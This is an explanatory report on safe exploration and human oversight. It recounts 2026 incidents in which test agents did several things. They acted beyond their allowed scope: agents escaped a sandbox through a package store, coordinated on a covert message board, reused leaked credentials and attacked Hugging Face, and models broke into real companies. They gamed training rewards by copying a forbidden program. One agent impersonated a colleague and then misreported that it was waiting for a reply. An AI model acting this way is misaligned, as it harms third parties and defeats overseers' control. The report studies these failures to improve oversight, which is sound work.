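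They illustrate this with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Administrators may rename accounts, so a general list of forbidden commands would probably have allowed this. The renaming was wrong because nothing in the task called for it. Writing out 𝒜 in full could have excluded it, but that would likely be difficult, since the managers of the cooling plants struggled to list their limits for a controller with only 12 settings.

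Whether an action is permitted can also depend on facts that the agent has wrong. The same commands may be an acceptable attack in a sealed exercise and a crime on the open internet. Actions that are harmless individually can also add up to something forbidden. One agent that creates a folder in a package store does no damage, but if many agents put messages in the folder names, they have built a communication channel that nobody approved.

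### The Hugging Face intrusion

That channel was central to the largest of the 2026 incidents. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in July with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but could download software from the package store.

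Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They were not paid for the assessment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

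Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through the package store and started a message board in the store. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

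The agents used login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and flaws in the platform. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production data service and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents' decisions to attack depended heavily on one another. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a working method. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%. A supervisor who had estimated the risk from agents working alone would have missed this effect.

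People at OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the package store unavailable. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it, so they rebuilt the store, closed the routes they knew about, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July.

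The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and stopped the active ExploitGym tests, then five days later stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In at least one case, on 27 June, the monitoring worked, but the person who received the alert misjudged how serious it was.

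### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the exercise was a simulation without internet access. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

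- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of company data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the software package described earlier, which contained malicious code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

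Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in AI training but does not specify how much training stopped.

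### Exploration, reward or faulty set-up?

In SafeOpt, an unsafe trial happens because the learner does not know that the setting is unsafe. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, since their instructions limited them to one specific security flaw. One agent refused to join for this reason. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. Better uncertainty estimates would not have stopped agents that had already recognized that the attack was out of scope.

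The agents were nevertheless exploring, in that they acted to gain information. They had quickly worked out the secret text that would prove success, but by a method the task did not allow, and they assumed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 44 in what the investigators call opportunistic exploration. An AI system made these counts, and nobody checked them in detail.

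Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. A system that optimized only for its own score would have little reason to do this. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do.

OpenAI puts more weight on reward. It says that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, and that training had taught them to do so. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the program, copied it, and received a positive reward. Such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. Both the reward in these tasks and the score in the July tests depended only on the result, not the method. The agents attacked Hugging Face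 to find out about a check that did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the secret text.

The set-up also had a large part in it. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that this 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (The benchmark's authors estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. Either that is too high, or models solved some of them by other methods.)

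The most plausible explanation is that the agents explored to find other ways to get a score, because they had been given impossible tasks and their training had rewarded them for scoring by any available method. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity in July, but the model would have kept the habit, which could have reappeared when it was given another task it could not do.

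Anthropic's incidents fit the set-up explanation better. The models had a false description of their situation, and the exercise told them to attack something without limiting where they could look. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is the company's judgement of its own products, and the three cases support it to different degrees:

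- The research model is the clearest case of exploration. It searched widely because it could not find its target, and stopped by itself once it had evidence that the system it had entered was real.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then argued itself out of the idea, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.
- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. The open connection explains how it got there but not why it continued.

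The research model was also the newest of the three. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### What sandboxes and permissions leave open

A sandbox protects everything that the agent cannot reach, but useful work usually needs something from outside, and each service that supplies it is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a package store that had one. OpenAI has since decided to run high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape. Anthropic's failure was simpler, because both companies involved believed that the environment was closed. Checking every connection from inside before the tests began could have revealed the mistake.

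Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do with its own account. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner probably couldn't have changed its name with an ordinary account in the company chat. It could still have sent its question to the wrong person, because permissions restrict what an account can do regardless of the reason. An agent can also gain access that nobody gave it. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents to use.

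Reversible actions help if the damage stays inside the system that somebody can restore. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of agent teams and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would simply have followed again. (A language model annotated the runs, so these numbers are approximate.)

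Restoring an agent can cause new damage. Suppose an agent pays a £400 invoice and then crashes, and the operator restores it to a point before the payment. Its records now show the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. Conventional software prevents this by giving each request a fixed code, which lets the bank reject duplicates. But a language model writes the request anew, perhaps with a different reference, so the bank may treat it as a separate payment. Outside the agent's system, a reversal may come too late. The registry removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but the package had already run on 15 systems.

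Cleaning the environment does not erase what a model has learned there. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, it wiped the message board that agents had been using. The research model had gone through training while that board was in use, and within three days its agents had invented a new one.

Spending limits cap the money an agent can lose, but many harmful actions are free. Mythos 5 failed to get money to pay for a phone number and published its package anyway. A limit for each agent also does little to restrict a group's spending, since 1,200 agents that may each spend £20 can spend £24,000 together.

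Limits on computing have the same weakness. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer, so a smaller computing budget would probably have kept some of them away. But the agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed the work of hundreds of other agents. Recruiters on the board also looked for agents with little budget left, because these had the least to lose from a risky experiment.

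## Human permission for risky steps and what it costs

Sandboxes, permissions and budgets limit the damage a bad action can do, but somebody still has to work out which actions are bad. A person can approve or block each step, but this takes an enormous amount of time when a system learns over millions of steps. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by training a program to take over from the person, or by having the system ask for help only in unfamiliar situations.

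### Three Atari games under human supervision

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the first approach on three old video games. Their scheme had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a new learner play a slowed-down game. The learner proposed an action for every frame. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty.
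2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The blocker took over, and the learner played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker scores each proposed action and stops those above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the learner can make progress in the game.

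Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic. They chose only outcomes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, so the supervisors, two of the researchers, did not need to play well. Many real accidents are harder to prevent. Even in Pong, a player often loses a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and a supervisor who steps in just before the loss cannot save the point.

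Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The scheme did much better:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without supervision |

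The Pong blocker also worked on learners not used in its training, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed badly. In this game, a well-timed death lets the player repeat part of the first level and collect more points, so training rewarded the learner for any death the blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the learner found a way to die in a situation that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. A blocker's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against a learner that benefits from the blocker's mistakes.

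### Why the Pong learner kept attempting catastrophes

A simpler plan is to penalise catastrophes heavily, without blocking them, and wait for the learner to stop causing them. Saunders and colleagues tried this too. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than all the reward a learner could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The penalised learners caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

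To find out why, the researchers counted how often the Pong learner still tried to enter the forbidden zone with the blocker active. They compared a learner that drew its actions at random from its own probabilities with one that always took the most probable action. They also tested both with learning switched off.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
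| Random draw | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | Off | 0 |

The learner without random choice made more attempts while it was still learning, so random choice cannot be the main cause. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched learning off.

This is a sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a neural network's earlier learning. (Here "catastrophic" describes the loss of that learning, not an accident.) Once a learner avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer receives penalties for entering it, so its new data contain few examples of the danger. Meanwhile, its weights keep changing to improve the rest of its play. After the learner had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

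A learner without a blocker therefore has to repeat the catastrophe from time to time to relearn that it is bad. Switching learning off made the attempts rarer, and stopped them in the learner that always took the most probable action. But a system that must adapt to changes such as a dirty chiller or a new building has to keep learning, so it also has to keep its blocker.

### The cost formula

The time a person must spend watching depends on how many examples the blocker needs. If the person takes an average time t to judge each observation and there are N observations, the total time is C = t × N.

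Most observations are safe, though, and the blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones to learn from. Let N_cat be that number, and let ρ be the number of observations for each catastrophic one. Then N = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. The blocker learned from 120 attempts. The cost was

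0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Later in training, when the learner had become good at avoiding the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with such a competent learner, perhaps because it had already practised on a similar game, the cost would have been

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

A person would need 110 days without sleep, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach a program to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen. Working faster would not solve the problem, because Saunders and colleagues say a person needs more than 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at 0.1 seconds the job would take two weeks.

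### Why better learners cost more to supervise

A clumsy learner gives the supervisor plenty of examples of catastrophic actions. At the start of the Pong experiment, the supervisor saw an attempted catastrophe about every two minutes. With the competent learner, the supervisor would have seen one about every 22 hours and spent the rest of the time confirming that safe actions were safe. The time the supervisor spends per catastrophe rises in proportion to ρ, which rises whenever the learner improves.

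A competent learner may still need a blocker. The Pong learner's remaining attempts came from forgetting, not lack of skill, and a learner that behaved well in one environment may not do so in another. Checking that a learner is safe enough takes longer the safer it must be. If attempts are independent, a supervisor must see about 300,000 observations without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 0.8 seconds each, this takes 67 hours. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, it takes 278 days.

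The same arithmetic is discouraging for language-model agents. In the review described in the previous section, Anthropic found unauthorised access to a real organisation in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would require about 2.8 million runs. At five minutes per run, reading them all would take one person 235,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

Some dangers also appear only late in learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can walk off ledges in many rooms, and learning systems in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year. At the Pong supervisor's speed, it would take about two and a half years of nonstop work.

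The formula also suggests two ways to reduce the supervisor's time. A blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N_cat. A learner that deliberately looks for catastrophes while a person is there to block them lowers ρ. If one attempt in ten were catastrophic, the Pong supervisor would finish in 16 minutes. Deliberately looking for catastrophes works only if the person reliably stops every attempt, or if the learner first looks for them in a simulation. A more efficient learner may raise ρ, because it learns to avoid catastrophes before the supervisor has seen enough of them.

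### Robots that learn from takeovers

More recent work on robots has reduced human labour considerably, partly by making better use of each intervention. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot while a person stood ready to take over by joystick. The robots learned from scratch, without a reward function. The tasks were to drive along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, and to follow a person at a suitable distance.

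A takeover shows that the robot's action was wrong and what the person would have done instead. The method trains a network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update then passes these values back to earlier steps, so the robot can learn to avoid situations that end in a takeover. The robot also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

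Each training run took 2,000 decisions at five per second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. In the corridor, the trained robot got past a walking person in 90% of trials and past stationary obstacles in 85%. A robot trained only to copy a similar amount of human driving got past the person in 45% of trials and the obstacles in 50%. The four-legged robot followed a person round a sharp turn in all 20 trials, although nobody had made such a turn in front of it during training, while the robot trained only to copy failed every time.

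These results are impressive for seven minutes of work, but the standard is lower than in the Atari experiment. A 90% success rate means the robot hit something or got stuck in 2 of 20 trials. Even a perfect record in 20 trials only rules out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 14%. The robots also chose only their forward speed and turning speed.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced most human takeovers with automatic ones. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduling program decides whether the learner or one of two automatic helpers controls the arm. One helper steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a planned sequence of movements, such as reopening the gripper and trying to grasp an object again. The scheduler learns from the results and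 regularly makes the learner work without help to measure the learner's progress.

People controlled the arm in 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, an established method in which an operator makes the corrections. The average success rate after training was higher, at 89.67% against 83.67% with HIL-SERL. In the longest run, which lasted 131 minutes, people controlled the arm for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds.

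But the learner received help in 56.04% of the steps, nearly all of it from the automatic helpers. Somebody had to provide the demonstrations and the planned movements, and without the planned movements the success rate fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tried this. A person also stood by to override the learner for safety, and most of the human takeovers happened early, when the inexperienced learner could get into unsafe states. The 0.77% measures how long people were in control. The cost in the Atari formula is the time they spend watching, and a run with 24 seconds of human control may still require somebody to watch for all 131 minutes.

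### The chance of getting through every step

The supervisor could stop watching if the system reliably asked for help when it needed it. Saunders and colleagues mention this possibility, but only if the system never misses a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine mathematically when a system can meet such a condition.

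In their model, the system faces a new situation x_t at each of T steps. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor would take. Let μ_t be the probability that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, assuming that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

The system never observes these probabilities. This is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely does not find out how close an accident was. The system can learn only from the mentor's answers.

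Most learning theory adds up rewards instead of multiplying probabilities, and counts a learner as successful if its average loss per step goes to zero. A low average loss can hide a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake has a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its average loss is only 1 in 100,000 per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 23,000.

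Plaut and colleagues measure the system by its regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all T situations minus the system's chance. They want the total regret, not the average, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the number of questions to be sublinear in T, meaning that the system asks in a smaller and smaller share of situations.

A system that asks only sometimes must apply old answers to new situations. The model makes this possible through an assumption called local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

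|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

For example, suppose a situation consists only of an outdoor temperature, and L is 0.001 per degree. If the mentor opened a valve at 30°C, then opening it at 32°C has a chance of avoiding catastrophe within 0.002 of the chance given by the mentor's own choice at 32°C. SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant in a similar role but requires its value, whereas the system here only requires that such an L exists.

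### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalisation alone is not sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any system that asks a sublinear number of questions, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In these environments, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. The risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalisation, but an answer from one section gives no information about the next.

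Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The system has to guess in those sections, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the system makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

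This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. If there are too few, the system can ask a question in every one. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake is so mild that the system may survive all of them. Plaut and colleagues use roughly √(gT) sections, where g is the number of questions and T is the number of steps, which is far more than g but far fewer than T. The result holds even if the system knows L and all the situations in advance.

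The theorem describes a worst case, in which the mentor follows thousands of unrelated rules. No real engineer would treat 30.01°C and 30.02°C as separate cases. The system can learn more from each question when the mentor's behaviour follows a simpler pattern.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "open the valve above some temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule opens the valve at 20°C and leaves it closed at 30°C. With this measure, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary cannot place each one exactly where it does the most harm. If the class is simple by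 a stricter measure, the result holds without this randomness.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. It uses a number ε to decide what counts as familiar, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. At each step it works as follows:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered differently.
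2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring higher weights, and looks at the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar situation in which the mentor, asked because of unfamiliarity, chose the same action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), it asks. If not, it takes the proposed action.

In the third step, the system asks the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in a similar situation. For example, if the policy proposes to close the valve at 30.1°C, and the mentor has opened it at 30°C but never closed it at a similar temperature, the system asks.

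Random questions identify the right policy and keep the number of mistakes small. Questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake mild, because local generalisation limits the added risk to L × ε^(1/n). Multiplying the maximum number of mistakes by the maximum added risk from each gives an upper limit on the regret. A smaller ε makes the system safer but requires more questions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that with a suitable ε, both the regret and the share of steps on which the system asks a question go to zero as T increases. They conclude that if a system can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes may be catastrophic, as long as it can ask for help. A longer period leads to a lower total risk because the designer chooses ε for the planned period, so a system that will run for longer asks more questions in total.

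### How many questions?

Without constants and logarithms, the limits are T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions and a regret of T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps they come to:

| Dimensions (n) | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

These are upper bounds, and an easier environment or a better algorithm might need far fewer questions. This algorithm would not do much better, though, because at the settings used in the proof, its random questions alone take up 10% of steps in one dimension and 72% in ten. The last column shows that in ten dimensions, the guarantee allows a chance of catastrophe about 50 percentage points higher than the mentor's, even though the system asks in most steps.

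The number of dimensions matters so much because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible situations. If ten answers cover a line, covering a square to the same accuracy takes a hundred, and covering a cube takes a thousand.

In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the controller makes a decision every five minutes, so a million decisions take about nine and a half years. If one number were enough to describe the plant's situation, the engineers would receive about 29 questions a day over that period, which one person could answer. But the controller observes 50 measurements, and with 50 dimensions the formula has it asking at 93% of steps, or about 270 times a day. In practice, many of the measurements rise and fall together and the plant visits only a small part of the possible range, so a well-designed system might ask much less often, though the theorem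 does not determine how much less.

Waiting for the questions to become rare does not help much either. According to the formula, a system in one dimension would reach a rate of 1% only over a trillion steps.

### When the system must also do its job

A system whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe could often meet it by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to systems that should also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently close off some states. The system has one attempt, with no resets.

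Suppose a learner must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back. No learner can do well without outside information. Under asymptotic optimality, a learner that chose wrongly would still count as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a wrong choice at the beginning counts against the learner at every later step.

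The proof builds up the system in three stages:

1. It starts with any learner that works well when it sees the right answer at every step, and gives it answers only at randomly chosen steps.
2. It adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which makes the system avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. It shows that the resulting system also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, without any further change.

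The third stage derives good performance from the second stage's safety guarantee, which may be surprising because safety alone does not normally ensure good performance. The guarantee covers every danger that satisfies local generalisation, and leaving the mentor's path can count as one of those dangers. A system that is unlikely to leave the path passes through much the same states as the mentor and collects similar rewards. If it does leave, it loses at most the reward from all T steps, so the expected loss is roughly T times the chance of leaving.

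This version needs fewer questions but has a weaker safety limit. For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The loss of reward could reach 3% of the maximum in one dimension and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues describe their limits as only barely sublinear in high dimensions, and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The numbers are large partly because the system starts with no information and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that existing records of safe operation could reduce the number of questions considerably.

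### How reliable is the mentor?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a system with a careless mentor will be careless too. Over long periods, the mentor has to be extremely safe. If each of its decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, it has only a 37% chance of making a million decisions without one. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better not to build a system for an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

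The theory also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but real supervisors make mistakes, and these had a large effect in the Road Runner experiment. After the early blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The researchers who made the mistakes had designed the experiment and worked for only a few hours, while supervisors who do this for months also get tired.

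A mistaken answer can do more harm in the asking algorithm than in ordinary supervision. If a tired engineer wrongly approves an action in an unfamiliar situation, the system stores the answer as evidence that the action is acceptable in all similar situations. If one of its candidate policies later proposes the action in such a situation, the system will not ask before taking it. Asking several people, or repeating some questions later, could catch such errors but would take more of people's time.

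The mentor must also answer in time. In the model, a question takes no time, and the mentor's action replaces the system's own. The Atari researchers had to slow the games down for their supervisors, which isn't possible with a car in traffic.

The 2025 guarantee is also limited when the system is more capable than the mentor, because it ensures only that the system will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 2019 result by Kosoy in which a system can approach the best possible reward if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes chooses the best action. But that result requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world, so it does not cover a machine that never meets the same situation twice.

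### Can the system tell what is unfamiliar?

The algorithm needs only the distance from the present situation to the nearest relevant one in its records, not a full description of how situations relate to danger. But this distance must reflect differences in danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a system that reads X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually have a similar cancer risk, so an answer about one applies to the other. But if the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, the distance between the two spots must be large, even though they look almost the same.

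The assumption of local generalisation is hard to avoid, because without it catastrophe can be inevitable even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class. But Plaut and colleagues compare the need for exact distances to the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is still a major open problem. Both papers contain only proofs, with no tests of the algorithm on a machine.

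An engineer may be able to build a reasonable measure of similarity for a physical machine from temperatures, speeds and loads. Building one for an agent that types commands is much harder. If the measure were based on spelling, the two deletion commands in the previous section would count as nearly identical, so the agent would not ask before using the dangerous one.

The Road Runner failure may have been easier to detect, because the learner got past the blocker in a situation that looked clearly different from the training examples. A system that measured visual distance from those examples might have stopped and called the supervisor. But unfamiliar scenes are not always dangerous, so such a system will also call the supervisor about harmless changes, such as new lighting in a corridor.

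Improving the distance measure can also increase the number of questions. To separate a harmless spot on an X-ray from a dangerous one, the system may need the spot's density, shape and position as well as its size. Over a million steps, the 2024 formula gives 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 460,000 with four.

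## How many systems one person can supervise

In the theory of asking for help, a single system asks questions of a mentor who answers at once. A person supervising a fleet must divide their time, so one machine's question may have to wait behind others. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can work alone, how long each question takes to handle, and whether the questions arrive separately or all together.

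### Neglect time and interaction time

Researchers who study teams of people and robots describe this with two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The fan-out is then

FO = (NT + IT) / IT.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the fan-out measure to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003, and the definitions of neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) to a 2005 paper they wrote with Crandall and Nielsen. If a robot works alone for 8 minutes (NT) and then needs 2 minutes of attention (IT), one person can run five of them. Some accounts simply divide NT by IT, which gives four, because they leave out the robot the operator is currently attending to.

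The formula assumes that the operator understands each robot's situation immediately and that no robot ever waits. Both assumptions make the result too high. Let S be the time the operator needs to work out what has happened to a robot since they last looked at it, and W the average time a robot waits for attention. Counting both gives

FO = NT / (IT + S + W) + 1.

With one minute for each, the fan-out in the example drops from five to three. Waiting takes none of the operator's time, but it lowers the fan-out because a waiting robot is not doing its job properly. The waiting time W also grows with the number of robots, so the operator's queue has to be worked out before the corrected formula can be used.

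The same reasoning applies to software. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) classifies the oversight of software agents as a problem of allocating attention.

### Experiments with several robots

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, has usually been small in experiments. Olsen and Wood asked people to assign goals to simulated robots in a search task, and found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which summarises their work, found no plateau in some tasks. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve robots per operator. It also notes that an operator who can send a single command to many robots spends much less time on each.

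*Plan or not* (2014) measured how much attention a robot took in a search-and-rescue task. Participants worked with the robot remotely while solving puzzles for points. The robot took up about 43% of their time if it could plan for itself and about 60% if it could not. Dividing 1 by these shares gives the fan-out, an estimate of how many such robots one person could supervise, which was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without. These estimates are calculated from the attention that one robot took, so they don't show how well someone would manage two at once.

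*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding several robots as they pushed their way through cluttered scenes. The researchers generated 20 scenes and compared guiding the robots one at a time with guiding them in groups of four. They ran each comparison twice, for a total of 40 single runs and 10 parallel ones. With a limit of 300 seconds per run, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time singly and 25 minutes in parallel. However, in parallel the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, and the system waited 15 seconds on average for the operator's input. This trade-off is worthwhile in a warehouse, where a robot arm does no harm by waiting 15 seconds.

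### One operator and 60 vehicles

Suppose each vehicle in a driverless fleet needs two minutes of help from a remote operator every two hours. The neglect time is 118 minutes and the interaction time is 2 minutes, so the fan-out is 60. With 60 vehicles, the operator would be busy every minute of the shift and could keep up only if the requests for help arrived exactly two minutes apart.

Real requests arrive irregularly. The simplest queueing model assumes that they arrive at random, independently of one another, and that the time needed for each also varies randomly. If ρ is the share of time for which the operator is busy, the average time from request to resolution is

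T = IT / (1 − ρ).

| Vehicles on the road | Operator busy | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 2 hours |

Going from 48 vehicles to 57 enlarges the fleet by less than a fifth but quadruples the delay. At 60 or more, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming.

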